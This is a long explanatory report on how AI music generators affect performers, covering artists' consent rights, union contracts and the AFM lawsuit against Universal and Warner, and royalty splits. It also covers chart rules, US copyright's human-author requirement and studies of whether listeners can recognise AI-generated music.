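Successful artists' contracts usually list uses that need the artist's approval, often including advertisements, political campaigns and sexually explicit films. Some artists can also veto samples or remixes. Training an AI model is not very similar to any of these uses. A veto over remixes might apply to the Remix mode in Udio's planned app, but it would not obviously stop Udio from training on the original recording.

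Contracts normally let the label use an artist's name and picture to promote the artist's records. That permission would be hard to extend to generating new songs in the artist's voice, and many US states separately give people rights over commercial use of their identity. Two court cases show roughly where those rights begin.

In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a television commercial. Ford's advertising agency had licensed the song's composition and, after Midler refused to take part, hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had not copied any of her recordings, but the court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate the singer's rights.

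Debra Laws lost a similar claim in 2006, after her label licensed a sample of her recording for a song by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. The same appeals court ruled that federal copyright law overrode her complaint about the use of her voice, because the voice was part of a recording whose copyright the label controlled.

A training licence looks more like Laws's case, since the AI company copies recordings with their owner's permission, while a generated song that imitates a singer looks more like Midler's. This probably explains why the labels ask artists for permission to use their voices but not to train AI on their recordings. Tennessee strengthened legal protection for voices in 2024 with a law that explicitly covers simulated ones. SAG-AFTRA's *National Board Preps for Negotiations* (2026) reports that leaders of the union, which represents US actors, broadcasters and recording singers,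 were still lobbying Congress in March 2026 for a national law, the NO FAKES Act.

The songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have filed a proposed class action against Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. They accuse the company of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The Borg are *Star Trek* villains who absorb other beings and erase their individuality.

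Isbell's suit raises claims that labels can't fully settle for performers, because owning a recording does not automatically give a label ownership of the singer's identity. But the musicians will probably have to show that Suno used their identities, not just that it trained on their recordings. Suno blocks direct requests for known artists, which may help its defence. A judge also has to approve the class before Isbell and the others can represent anyone else. Even if the suit succeeds, session players may gain little, since few listeners could identify a studio bassist by sound.

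### What the labels' opt-ins cover

When a label promises that artists can opt in, it could mean that they can choose whether a model trains on their recordings, whether it generates their voices, or whether users can rework their songs. The labels' promises mostly concern generating voices and reworking songs.

Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, promised in October 2025 that the company would not license any model that used an artist's voice, or put an artist's existing songs into new ones, without the artist's consent. Universal apparently doesn't think this covers every model trained on a singer's records, though someone could argue that all such models use her voice. According to Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026), the majors seem to be planning to let Udio train on their whole catalogues without consulting artists or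 writers, while asking artists to approve voice clones and writers to approve remixes and mash-ups. Neither Universal nor Warner has published its policy in enough detail to confirm this.

| Label | Training on recordings | An artist's voice or likeness in new songs | Existing songs in new songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Apparently no individual opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Warner | Apparently no individual opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in for songwriters |
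| Sony (Klay only) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Participating artists only |

Suno's terms for Believe and TuneCore show that an opt-in for training is possible in practice. It would be harder for a major label, whose older contracts may involve artists who have died or can't be found. But the majors already have to locate many of these artists or their heirs to pay them.

However, a single refusal has almost no effect on a model trained on tens of millions of recordings. In *Musicians Take On A.I*, an article for the New York local of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), Elsila (2026) argues that musicians have leverage as a group because AI companies need very large collections of music. This is plausible, but it depends on how a union would use that leverage. If each of the 40 players on an orchestral recording had a veto, one player could block the recording's use and deprive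 the other 39 of any payment. A union could avoid this problem by giving or withholding consent for all its members, but they would have to accept a majority decision.

A singer can change her mind later about letting users generate her voice, and Udio can add or remove her. But if she objects to training after the model is finished, the company has to either retrain it without her recordings or keep the model that was trained on them.

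### The singers' agreement

SAG-AFTRA's Sound Recordings Code sets minimum terms for singers on the recordings it covers. Its members approved the current version on 30 April 2024 with 97.69 percent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Members Ratify Sound Recordings Contract*. The union describes the code's AI terms as the first in the music industry to be collectively bargained.

SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, an appendix to the code, requires a label to get a singer's consent before it releases a recording that features a digital replica of the singer's voice. The singer must give that consent in a separate document with a reasonably specific description of the intended use, so a clause in a new recording contract isn't enough. Each project needs new consent, although a whole album counts as one project.

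A label can still rely on consent that royalty artists gave before the union's members approved the code, even if they gave it in general terms and not in a separate document. As an exception, artists who have earned at least $7 million in royalties may give blanket consent when they sell their rights and royalties to an investor. If a singer has died and neither the label nor the union can find a representative, the union may consent in the singer's place.

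The code's definition of a replica may exclude much of what AI music generators do. It covers only a voice made "exclusively from recordings featuring the voice of that individual Artist" or from earlier replicas of that voice. A dedicated clone of one singer fits this definition, but a model that learned from thousands of singers may not, even if it can imitate one of them on request. The code also excludes sound-alikes, samples and remixes, and it has no rule on consent to training.

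The remedies are modest too. If a singer disputes the consent, she can ask the label to stop distributing the track. If the label promptly makes a good-faith effort to do so, she can't take the dispute further. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can order the label to stop and award damages for her actual loss, up to the label's net revenue from the track.

When a label releases a replica of a singer's voice, a featured artist earns whatever her contract provides, while a session singer gets at least the fee for three sides. A side is the code's unit for one short track. At the 2026 solo rate of $316 per side on SAG-AFTRA's rate sheet, the minimum would be $948.

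The code also applies when a label releases a track with a synthetic voice in place of a singer it would otherwise have hired. The label must pay streaming royalties into the Sound Recordings Distribution Fund "as though a human performer had voiced the track", according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025). This removes some of the saving from not hiring a singer. But the rule applies only if US copyright law protects the recording, and it probably doesn't protect a track made entirely by a generator. The label would then owe the fund nothing for such a track, even though this kind of recording employs the fewest people.

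The code expires on 31 December 2026. US labour law usually obliges employers to keep most terms of an expired agreement in force while they negotiate a new one. Under the code, though, some of the labels' duties over synthetic voices end at expiry regardless, including the duty to bargain over pay when they license tracks with those voices for film or other media. SAG-AFTRA planned to start negotiating a successor in August and does not appear to have announced one by early December.

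### The session musicians' lawsuit

Instrumentalists have a different union, the AFM. Its contract with the labels, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, contains no terms written for AI. The union instead relies on Article 21(a), a new-use clause whose history goes back to the 1940s.

The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) reproduces the main part of the clause. The clause applies when a label uses a recording made under the agreement since January 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The label must pay the musicians what "would be required under the AFM agreement that would then be effective" if they had originally made the recording for that purpose. For example, if a label licenses a pop record for a film, the musicians receive roughly what they would have earned by playing a session for the film.

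The label must also notify the union on a form attached to the agreement, listing the recordings, the artists on them, the intended use, the date of the licence and the company receiving it.

On 5 June 2026 the AFM sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York, alleging that they had licensed thousands of recordings to AI companies without paying the players or sending these notices. The AI companies are Udio in Universal's case, and Udio and Suno in Warner's. After Warner's parent company objected that it had never signed the agreement, the union replaced it as a defendant with two Warner labels, Warner Records and Atlantic.

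The labels accept that their agreement does not cover AI licences, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that Article 21(a) sets no price itself and relies on another AFM agreement for one. The union has an agreement that sets a price for film licences, but none for training a model. Universal's lawyers told the court that a payment based on a non-existent agreement "is no payment at all", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. In a letter to the judge, Warner Music Group (2026) added that musicians own no copyright in the recordings, so any right to payment has to come from a contract.

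At a hearing on 21 July the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that there was no AI rate and no underlying agreement for AI use. But Judge Edgardo Ramos also pressed the labels, asking why they shouldn't pay the music's authors when the labels were presumably benefiting from the licences. He compared the dispute to sampling in rap, which unions, artists and labels had eventually resolved through negotiation, and asked why AI was different. Universal's lawyer, Orin Snyder, agreed with the judge's summary that the company had to sit down with the union or the artists and work out how they would benefit.

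The union answered the labels' motions to dismiss on 4 September. One of its main arguments, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, is that the agreement's sampling rules already set a price for part of what AI companies do. Those rules apply when someone encodes part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. The union also argues that the duty to notify is a separate obligation, because otherwise a label could avoid it by never sending a notice.

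Warner replies that the notice requirement exists only for new uses for which another agreement sets a price. In its view, the union's reading would force labels to report every licence they grant.

The union's claim for notice looks stronger than its claim for payment, because a judge can order a label to fill in a form without setting a price. On payment, the words "would then be effective" fit the labels' reading well, and the sampling rules fit training poorly, because a model can learn from a recording without playing any of it back. The sampling rules fit Udio's Remix mode better. The union has also suggested that generated songs may reach streaming services or films, where rates already exist. This argument is more promising against Warner, because users can export songs from Suno but not from Udio.

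Article 21(a) exists partly to deal with uses that nobody expected, but those are the uses least likely to have an agreement of their own. Under the labels' reading, though, musicians would go unpaid for such uses until their union persuaded the labels to add a price. Warner's lawyer told the judge that the parties had disagreed about whether an existing agreement applied to video games and foreign licensing, and had then settled the matter in bargaining. The union uses the same history to argue that the contract's meaning is open to dispute, which may be enough at this stage for the case to continue.

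How the payment is calculated could greatly change what a label owes. Suppose 10,000 recordings had five session musicians each, and a court awarded each musician a hypothetical $500 per recording. The label would owe $25 million, the entire annual licence fee in the earlier example. If the musicians instead received a percentage of the fee, as the agreement already provides for video games, the label would never pay them more than it received.

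Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, notes that if the case goes ahead, the labels may have to disclose their AI licences and the recordings they handed over. If Ramos dismisses it, the musicians will have to rely on bargaining. The parties were due to finish their written arguments on 11 September. Ramos had paused the exchange of evidence and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

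### Bargaining over AI

The AFM is negotiating a new agreement with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records while it sues two of them. The previous agreement expired on 31 January 2026, and the parties extended its rates to 31 July, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. Warner's lawyers said that by July the two sides had exchanged proposals on AI pay. Warner calls the lawsuit an attempt to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". The union replies that the agreement has no arbitration procedure, so the union had to go to court to enforce it.

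On 20 October the union launched a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. The union wants musicians to have the right to approve or refuse AI training, to receive credit, and to be paid both for AI uses and from the labels' licensing deals, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *'Human Made, Human Paid'* (2026). The campaign does not call for a ban on AI, and its main web page, American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), says the union is not fighting "technology or tools for music creation".

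The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) describes a larger dispute over whether the owner of a recording can bargain away interests that belong to the people who played on it. US copyright law gives the labels a strong argument because session musicians normally own no part of the recording, so the union needs a right to refuse in its contract. Even if a court accepted the union's whole case on Article 21(a), musicians would get money and information but no right to refuse.

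The talks were due to resume on 3 November. A month later neither side appeared to have announced a deal.

### Where $100 of licence money might go

Suppose an AI company pays a label $100, and the label assigns all of it to one singer's recordings. The $100 covers only the recordings, not the compositions.

When a label licenses recordings for AI training, it has to decide which royalty clause applies. A contract may pay the artist 20 percent when the label sells or streams a recording but 50 percent when it licenses the recording to another company. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered a contract for Eminem's early recordings that paid between 12 and 20 percent on records sold and half of net receipts on recordings licensed to others. Universal had been treating iTunes downloads as sales, but the court ruled that they were licences, so the higher rate applied. Many later contracts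 name downloads and streams to prevent this argument. AI training deals seem to fit the licensing clause even more clearly than iTunes downloads did, so artists with older contracts may have a good claim to the higher rate.

If the singer's royalties have not yet repaid her advance, the label credits her share to her account but pays her nothing. The table compares possible results, including a hypothetical 5 percent payment to session musicians.

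| Terms | Credited to the singer | Paid to the singer | Paid to session musicians | Kept by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% royalty, advance repaid | $20 | $20 | $0 | $80 |
| 20% royalty, advance not repaid | $20 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| 50% royalty, advance repaid | $50 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| 50% royalty, advance not repaid | $50 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| 20% royalty, advance repaid, 5% to session musicians | $20 | $20 | $5 | $75 |
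| Label treats the fee as general income | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

In 2021 and 2022, all three majors announced that they would disregard the unrecouped balances of many artists who had signed before 2000 and received no advances since. Those artists could therefore receive AI income from their recordings instead of having it applied to those balances, if the label assigns them any.

The last row is the worst for the singer, and a contract may allow it. An AI company often pays for a whole catalogue at once, so no part of the fee belongs to a particular recording until the label decides how to divide it. Settlement money raises a similar problem. Warner has told the court that no AFM agreement entitles musicians to a share of what the labels recover in litigation.

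The majors faced the same question over their Spotify shares, which also came with catalogue-wide deals. All three eventually promised artists a share of the proceeds. Warner credited artists' accounts with about $126 million, a quarter of the $504 million from its sale, but could count that money against advances the artists had not yet earned back. Sony paid artists whether or not they had earned back their advances. Universal promised to do the same after Taylor Swift made it a condition of signing in 2018. Public pressure and Swift's bargaining power thus led to payments that contracts may not have required, but the money went to featured artists rather than session players.

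The labels have promised less for AI money. Universal says its AI agreements ensure that artists and songwriters are compensated, but it gives no percentage. The day after Universal settled with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, a non-profit, publicly asked what share artists would get, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*. Complete Music Update (2026) reported a general assumption that the majors would set artists' AI royalties by themselves and offer session musicians nothing. Houghton claims that the labels keep all the proceeds but offers no evidence, and outsiders can't check because the terms are secret. Suno resisted showing its Warner agreement to Universal and Sony during their lawsuit, according to Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case*.

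The likely payments per recording are small. A $25 million fee spread equally over 5 million recordings is $5 each. At 20 percent, the featured artist would get $1, and at 5 percent, the session musicians would share 25 cents. The label's artists could still gain overall as a group, since they needed only about 13 percent of the fee in the earlier example to make up for dilution, but a guitarist who lost one booking would be worse off.

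### Why it is hard to pay for influence

A fairer-sounding method would pay the people whose recordings shaped each generated song. In principle, one can define the influence of a recording as

log P(song | all recordings) − log P(song | all recordings except this one)

where P is the probability that a model gives to the generated song after training on the recordings listed. If leaving out a Motown single made the song much less likely, the single had a large influence on it.

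To calculate exactly how much each recording influenced a particular song the model produced, a developer would have to retrain the model without each recording in turn. A collection of 10 million recordings would require 10 million extra training runs, and even one run is expensive. Researchers have cheaper ways to estimate the answer, such as measuring how strongly each recording influenced the model's output during training. But nobody can check these estimates against the exact answer for a commercial model.

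The definition also understates influence when many recordings are similar. If 1,000 country recordings use nearly the same drum pattern, the model will learn it even if one of them is missing. Each drummer's measured influence is then close to zero, even though the model learned the pattern from their recordings collectively. One could test many different combinations of recordings and average the results, but that would take many times more computation, and the amount needed was already impractical.

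Similarity is much easier to measure than influence. Software can compare a generated song with every recording in a catalogue and pay the owners of the closest matches. But two recordings can sound alike without either having influenced the other, and a model can produce something close to a recording that was not in its training data. Payment by similarity would also favour famous recordings with a recognisable sound over the ordinary session work that may have taught a model most of its basic technique.

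A session musician's share is also hard to calculate, because a model normally trains on the finished mix, in which the bass, drums and voices are already combined. Even if a label could perfectly trace a model's output to the recordings that influenced it, it would still have to decide how much of that influence came from the bassist. The credits for many older records are also incomplete. The notices that the AFM is demanding would help identify the musicians, but would not settle how much each one contributed.

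Musicians can be paid without solving any of this. One way is Udio's planned payment for each creation, but players whom no user would think to choose would get nothing from it. A label could instead pay a fixed percentage of its AI income into a fund and divide it by a rule the union accepts, such as the number of covered recordings each musician has played on. SAG-AFTRA's terms for synthetic voices already work roughly like this, since nobody has to prove whose singing the voice came from. But such a fund would reward past work, so a drummer with 40 years of sessions would receive the most, while a 22-year-old who had hoped to replace him in the studio would get almost nothing.

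## Labels' own AI tools and AI-generated acts

A label that released music without performers would owe no featured-artist royalties or session fees. No major label has announced plans to do this. The tools the major labels are developing with technology companies are mostly meant for musicians, though they can let one musician do work that another would otherwise have done.

### What the labels are building

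Universal announced an alliance with Stability AI the day after it settled with Udio. They plan to make fully licensed tools for professional artists, producers and songwriters, according to Stability AI (2025). Warner announced similar plans with Stability three weeks later. Neither partnership appears to have released anything yet. In September 2026 Warner's Robert Kyncl listed Stability among the partners that had yet to launch services for fans, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Warner's product may therefore be for fans as well as professionals.

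Stability AI already has a model, Stable Audio, that can generate a whole piece of music from a prompt, and it describes the model's training data as fully licensed. Whether a tool based on such a model assists or replaces performers depends on how people use it. A producer might use it to add a bass line instead of hiring a bassist.

Universal's partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced in January 2026, centres on Music Flamingo, a model that analyses music but doesn't generate it. Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland developed the model, which can describe a recording's chords, structure and mood. Universal wants to use it to help listeners find songs, and artists could use it to analyse their own work, according to Headliner's *Universal Music Group partners with NVIDIA AI to pioneer responsible AI music*. The companies also plan an incubator where artists would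 help design creation tools. They call the incubator "a direct antidote to generic, 'AI slop' outputs", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s latest major AI partnership arrives via tech giant NVIDIA*, but have not said whether its tools will generate audio.

Sony has put more effort into tracking the use of its music and artists. In March 2025 Sony Music co-led a $16 million investment in Vermillio, whose software searches the internet for uses of a person's work, name or likeness. The software can send takedown requests and collect payments for licensed uses, and costs $4,000 a month plus a transaction fee, according to Axios' *Sony Music backs AI rights startup Vermillio* (2025).

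Sony Music's parent company has also developed a way to estimate whose music contributed to an AI-generated song. It might attribute 30 percent of a song to the Beatles and 10 percent to Queen, according to ARY News' *Sony develops technology to track copyrighted music in AI songs* (2026). If the AI developer cooperates, Sony can examine the model directly. Otherwise, it compares the song with a music database, but this comparison measures similarity rather than influence.

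| Project | Assists a performer | Replaces a recorded part | Recreates a voice | Generates a whole track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal–Stability AI | Stated aim | Probably possible | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Warner–Stability AI | Stated aim | Probably possible | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Universal–NVIDIA: Music Flamingo | Yes, by analysing music | No | No | No |
| Universal–NVIDIA: incubator | Stated aim | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
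| Sony–Vermillio | Protects rights | No | No | No |
| Sony Group's attribution tool | Could help with payment | No | No | No |

Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs also covers joint development of audio products for artists and songwriters, but Universal Music Group has not described them.

### Recreating a singer's voice

The majors have already released songs with recreated voices. In May 2024 Warner's Nashville label released "Where That Came From" by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke. The singer James Dupré recorded the song. The production team used a model trained on Travis's old vocal tracks to give the recording Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing and timing, according to the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). Universal used a similar method that October for a Spanish version of Brenda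 Lee's "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree".

This process still needs someone to sing, so it doesn't save a label the cost of a vocalist. It also gave listeners a new Travis song that he could not have recorded unaided. But it could indirectly harm other performers. If a label can keep releasing songs in the voices of retired or dead singers, it may have less reason to spend money on new singers. There have been too few of these releases to show that this has happened.

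### Who signed the AI-generated acts

Several AI-generated acts have found an audience, and none of the best-known ones appears to have a contract with a major.

| Act | What AI supplied | Company behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet | Music and voice | Hallwood Media, independent |
| Jacub | Voice and parts of the music | Stellar Music, a Danish publisher |
| The Velvet Sundown | Music, voices and images, with human direction | No known label |
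| Breaking Rust | Reportedly the whole song | No known label |

Telisha Jones, a poet and designer from Mississippi, created the AI artist Xania Monet by using Suno to turn her poems into songs. One of the songs reached number one on Billboard's R&B Digital Song Sales chart, and in September 2025 Jones signed with Hallwood, a company led by a former executive of Universal's Interscope label. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* puts the deal at $3 million. But Taylor (2025), in *Meet Xania Monet, the AI artist that just signed a record deal*, says $3 million was the highest bid and describes the final deal only as "multimillion-dollar".

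Xania Monet's catalogue had received 9.8 million US streams by then, worth about $49,000 at half a cent each. But 5.4 million of those came in a single week. At that pace, the songs would earn about $1.4 million a year, so the bidders were betting that her popularity would last.

The Decoder reports that the majors' subsidiaries made Xania Monet no offers because the majors were suing Suno. Windpress' *AI R&B artist Xania Monet signs multimillion-dollar deal after chart surge*, a weaker source, reports that one unnamed major bid anyway. Either way, the obstacle seems to have been the lawsuit rather than a general refusal to sign AI-generated acts. Warner no longer faces that obstacle because it has since settled with Suno.

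The Velvet Sundown looked like an ordinary rock band when it appeared on Spotify in June 2025. It attracted about a million monthly listeners, apparently without a record company's help, before its profile acknowledged its use of AI. Later that year, Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, though a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

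Jacub's "Jag vet, du är inte min" was a bigger hit, reaching number one on Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026. But IFPI Sweden kept it off the official chart, Sverigetopplistan, which does not accept songs that are mainly AI-generated (Music Business Worldwide, *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts*). Stellar Music acknowledged that AI had generated the voice and parts of the music. It argued that the feelings in the song were still real because human songwriters and producers had made it (Piracy Monitor, *Sweden's music charts banned an AI-created song*).

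### Chart rules

On 29 July 2026 the three majors and several independent companies proposed similar rules for charts worldwide, and IFPI (2026) adopted them the next day. To chart, a recording made with generative AI must be "substantially human made", use only lawful and authorised AI services, and raise no suspicion of chart manipulation. Its release must also comply with the AI service's terms, so a song made on Suno's free plan, which doesn't allow commercial use, should not qualify.

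IFPI has applied the rules to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with more than 20 others, including Sweden's. The main US and British charts are not on its list. Billboard had already let AI-generated songs chart, according to MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list*.

Australia's ban on AI-generated tracks took effect with the official chart dated 31 August. *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that humans must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. ARIA, which runs the chart, can remove a song retrospectively and ask for a number-one award back, though artists can appeal with evidence of how they made the recording (ARIA, 2026).

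When ARIA announced these rules, a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the Australian producer Josh Fawaz had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of the chart for Australian singles. Its vocals and drums were AI-generated, and commercial radio stations kept playing it after he disclosed this. In one week it made up 36 percent of the Australian music that KIIS Sydney played on weekdays between 6am and 6pm, according to The Music's *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music*. The song was therefore helping stations meet a local music quota meant to support Australian artists. A cover like this still pays the owners of the composition, but not the singer and drummer who might otherwise have performed on it.

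Chart rules therefore have a limited effect. They deny AI-generated songs publicity and awards, but streaming services and radio stations can keep playing them.

The chart rules also leave unclear which AI services count as authorised. Warner, Universal and Sony all support the rules, but Warner has licensed Suno's v6 while the other two are suing over it, and the rules do not specify whether one label's licence is enough. A song made entirely with v6 would fail the human-made requirement anyway, but the question could arise for a human-performed song with a few v6 sounds.

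### Why US copyright needs a human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the US rule that copyright needs a human author after the Copyright Office refused to register an image with his AI system as its sole author. He lost in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 2 March 2026. That leaves the rule in place, but the court could still consider it in future, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

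Most disputes over songs will be harder than Thaler's, because a person usually contributes something. The Copyright Office's January 2025 report concluded that prompts alone don't give someone enough control over the result to make them its author. Its staff asked an image generator for a cat reading a newspaper and got a picture with an unrequested human hand holding the paper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. The Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, and concluded that merely choosing the best result isn't authorship.

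A person can hold copyright in creative material they give an AI generator if it is still recognisable in the output. For example, an artist gave a generator her own drawing, and the Copyright Office registered the parts still visible in the finished image. By the same reasoning, a songwriter who uploads a recording of herself humming a melody should keep her rights in the melody if the generated song uses it.

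A person can also own creative changes to AI-generated material, or a creative arrangement of it. An Office representative told WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, that by 2025 the Office had registered more than a thousand works whose applicants had disclosed and disclaimed the AI-generated parts.

A court in Colorado may soon rule on how much human direction is enough for copyright. Jason Allen wants to register an image he generated with Midjourney and then edited. He argues that photographers can own pictures partly shaped by chance, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. The government answered that his prompts only communicated ideas and that he could have registered his own edits if he had agreed to disclaim the rest. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and the court does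 not appear to have ruled since.

Other countries may protect more AI-generated work. British law has long given 50 years of protection to some computer-generated works without a human author, although it was unclear in 2025 how this applied to generative AI. In 2023 a Beijing court protected an image whose maker had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result. A label could own the copyright to an AI-generated song in one country but not in another.

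### Human lyrics, an AI voice and human editing

Suppose a songwriter writes the words to a ballad and enters them into a music generator with the prompt "slow soul, female voice, piano". She generates 20 versions, cuts them into sections and builds a song from a dozen of the pieces. The table shows how the Copyright Office's guidance applies to the result.

| Part of the song | Made by | Protected in the US? | What someone else could do |
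|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Songwriter | Yes | Use them only with a licence |
| Melody and chords | Generator | Probably not | Write new words to the same tune |
| Piano and drums | Generator | Probably not | Sample them for free |
| Vocal | Generator | Only the lyrics in it | Sample passages without words |
| Choice and order of sections | Songwriter | Yes, if creative enough | Arrange the same pieces differently |

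She can probably stop someone from uploading the whole song, because the copy would include her lyrics and arrangement, but she can't stop a producer from taking the piano part. Her claim to the arrangement would be much weaker if she had joined only two or three sections, since the Office generally considers such a small selection too simple to protect.

If she had hired someone to sing the words and then used AI to change the singer's voice, she would have a much stronger claim to the vocal. The Office registered the Randy Travis recording for this reason. Tools that offer finer control over each part of a song may also let users own more of it, but the Office judges each case separately.

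An instrumental generated from a single prompt has the weakest claim to copyright, because it has no human-written lyrics to protect. This is awkward for a label that wants to replace session players, because background instrumentals are probably among the easiest music to generate.

### Whether a label gains by replacing its performers

Streaming services pay whoever supplies a track, so a label can earn royalties from a recording that copyright doesn't protect. Royalties for the composition are more limited, because the Copyright Office has said that songs without a human author do not qualify for the blanket licence under which US streaming services pay some songwriter royalties. Without copyright, a label would also lose money when a film company or another musician used the audio without paying, and it could not rely on decades of exclusive income from its catalogue.

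Suppose a label pays a featured artist 20 percent of a recording's revenue. An AI-generated recording that is equally popular will be more profitable for the label if

0.2R + C > k × R

where R is the revenue over the recording's life, C is the extra cost of recording human performers, and k is the share of revenue lost for lack of copyright. The table assumes that k is 25 percent. All the numbers are invented.

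| | Revenue | Extra recording cost | Label's profit with performers | Label's profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background piano piece | $4,000 | $1,500 | $1,700 | $3,000 |
| Hit song | $10 million | $200,000 | $7.8 million | $7.5 million |

In this example the label should replace the pianist but keep the pop star. The result for the hit depends heavily on k. If the missing copyright cost only 10 percent of revenue, the AI version would earn the label $9 million. But the formula assumes that listeners like both versions equally, and a pop star's fans may be attached to the star as much as to the song.

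Adding human work to an AI-generated track strengthens the label's copyright but can also reduce its savings, because the singers' union agreement requires payment for a synthetic voice only when copyright protects the track.

Low costs may not help a label for long, because anyone with a $10 Suno subscription can also generate piano music for studying. A label that fired its pianists would have little to offer that thousands of other people couldn't. A label's advantages are marketing and exclusive rights to popular artists and recordings, so it has more reason to replace a star's backing musicians than the star.

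This may also be why the labels support the human-author rule. Their trade body, the RIAA, welcomed the Copyright Office's report, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Can AI-generated content be copyrighted?* The rule does not affect most of the labels' existing catalogue, and it makes it harder for Suno's users to build their own.

### What the majors have released

The majors' own releases mostly fit their support for human-made music. Human singers performed the Travis song and the Spanish Brenda Lee song, and AI then changed their voices. Warner's German business signed Noonoouri, a computer-animated character, in 2023, but her voice was also a human singer's, altered by AI. Universal's Capitol label signed the virtual rapper FN Meka in 2022 and dropped the project within days, after complaints that it relied on racist stereotypes. FN Meka's makers had promoted it as AI-powered,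 though a person performed the vocals.

The majors have come closest to replacing performers in background music. In 2019 Warner agreed to distribute 20 albums by Endel, a Berlin company whose software assembles soundscapes for sleep and concentration. Unlike a modern AI music generator, the software arranged sounds that a human composer had prepared. But the deal still let Warner release hundreds of tracks without booking musicians to perform each one, and listeners to this kind of music are the least likely to care who is playing.

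Warner's licence to Suno is harder to reconcile with its public position. Warner supports chart rules that exclude wholly AI-generated songs, yet it supplied music to train a generator that makes them. This makes commercial sense if Warner wants to be paid when people make such songs but doesn't want them to compete with its own. But Suno's v6 subscribers can release their songs, so Warner can help to replace performers without signing an AI-generated act.

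## How listeners respond to music nobody performed

Replacing a performer with AI is only profitable for a label if people keep playing the record. That depends on whether listeners can recognise AI-generated music, whether they like it when they don't know how it was made, and whether they still choose it once they know. Researchers have tested all three questions, though mostly with generators that newer models have since replaced.

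### Whether people can tell

In the best-known result, 97 percent of people surveyed couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in October 2025. Each person heard two AI-generated clips and one human-made clip, according to Oman Observer's *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human-made clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

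Only 3 percent of respondents passed. If passing meant classifying all three clips correctly, random guessing would have produced a pass rate of 12.5 percent. The actual rate may have been lower because the 1970 recording sounded artificial to respondents, or because many answered that they didn't know. Three rock clips are too few to show how well people recognise AI-generated music in general.

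In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test with 308 listeners in mid-2025. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025 with songs by independent musicians from before Suno existed. When the pairs were random, listeners who picked one song as AI-generated were right 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics.

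These percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers in which people thought that both songs or neither were AI-generated, or couldn't decide. If those count as wrong, about a third of all answers were right. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music. Somebody listening to a playlist seldom has a closely matched human song for comparison, so the random pairs are probably more like everyday listening. Suno has retired the models behind these songs, and songs made with v6 may be harder to spot.

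When listeners explained their choices, they mostly mentioned vocals and lyrics, which instrumental music lacks. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 musically trained people to guess who had composed a series of melodies, and found that the guesses were only very weakly related to the true answers. The study used melodies rather than finished recordings, so the result is more relevant to composers than to session players.

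### Whether people like it when they don't know

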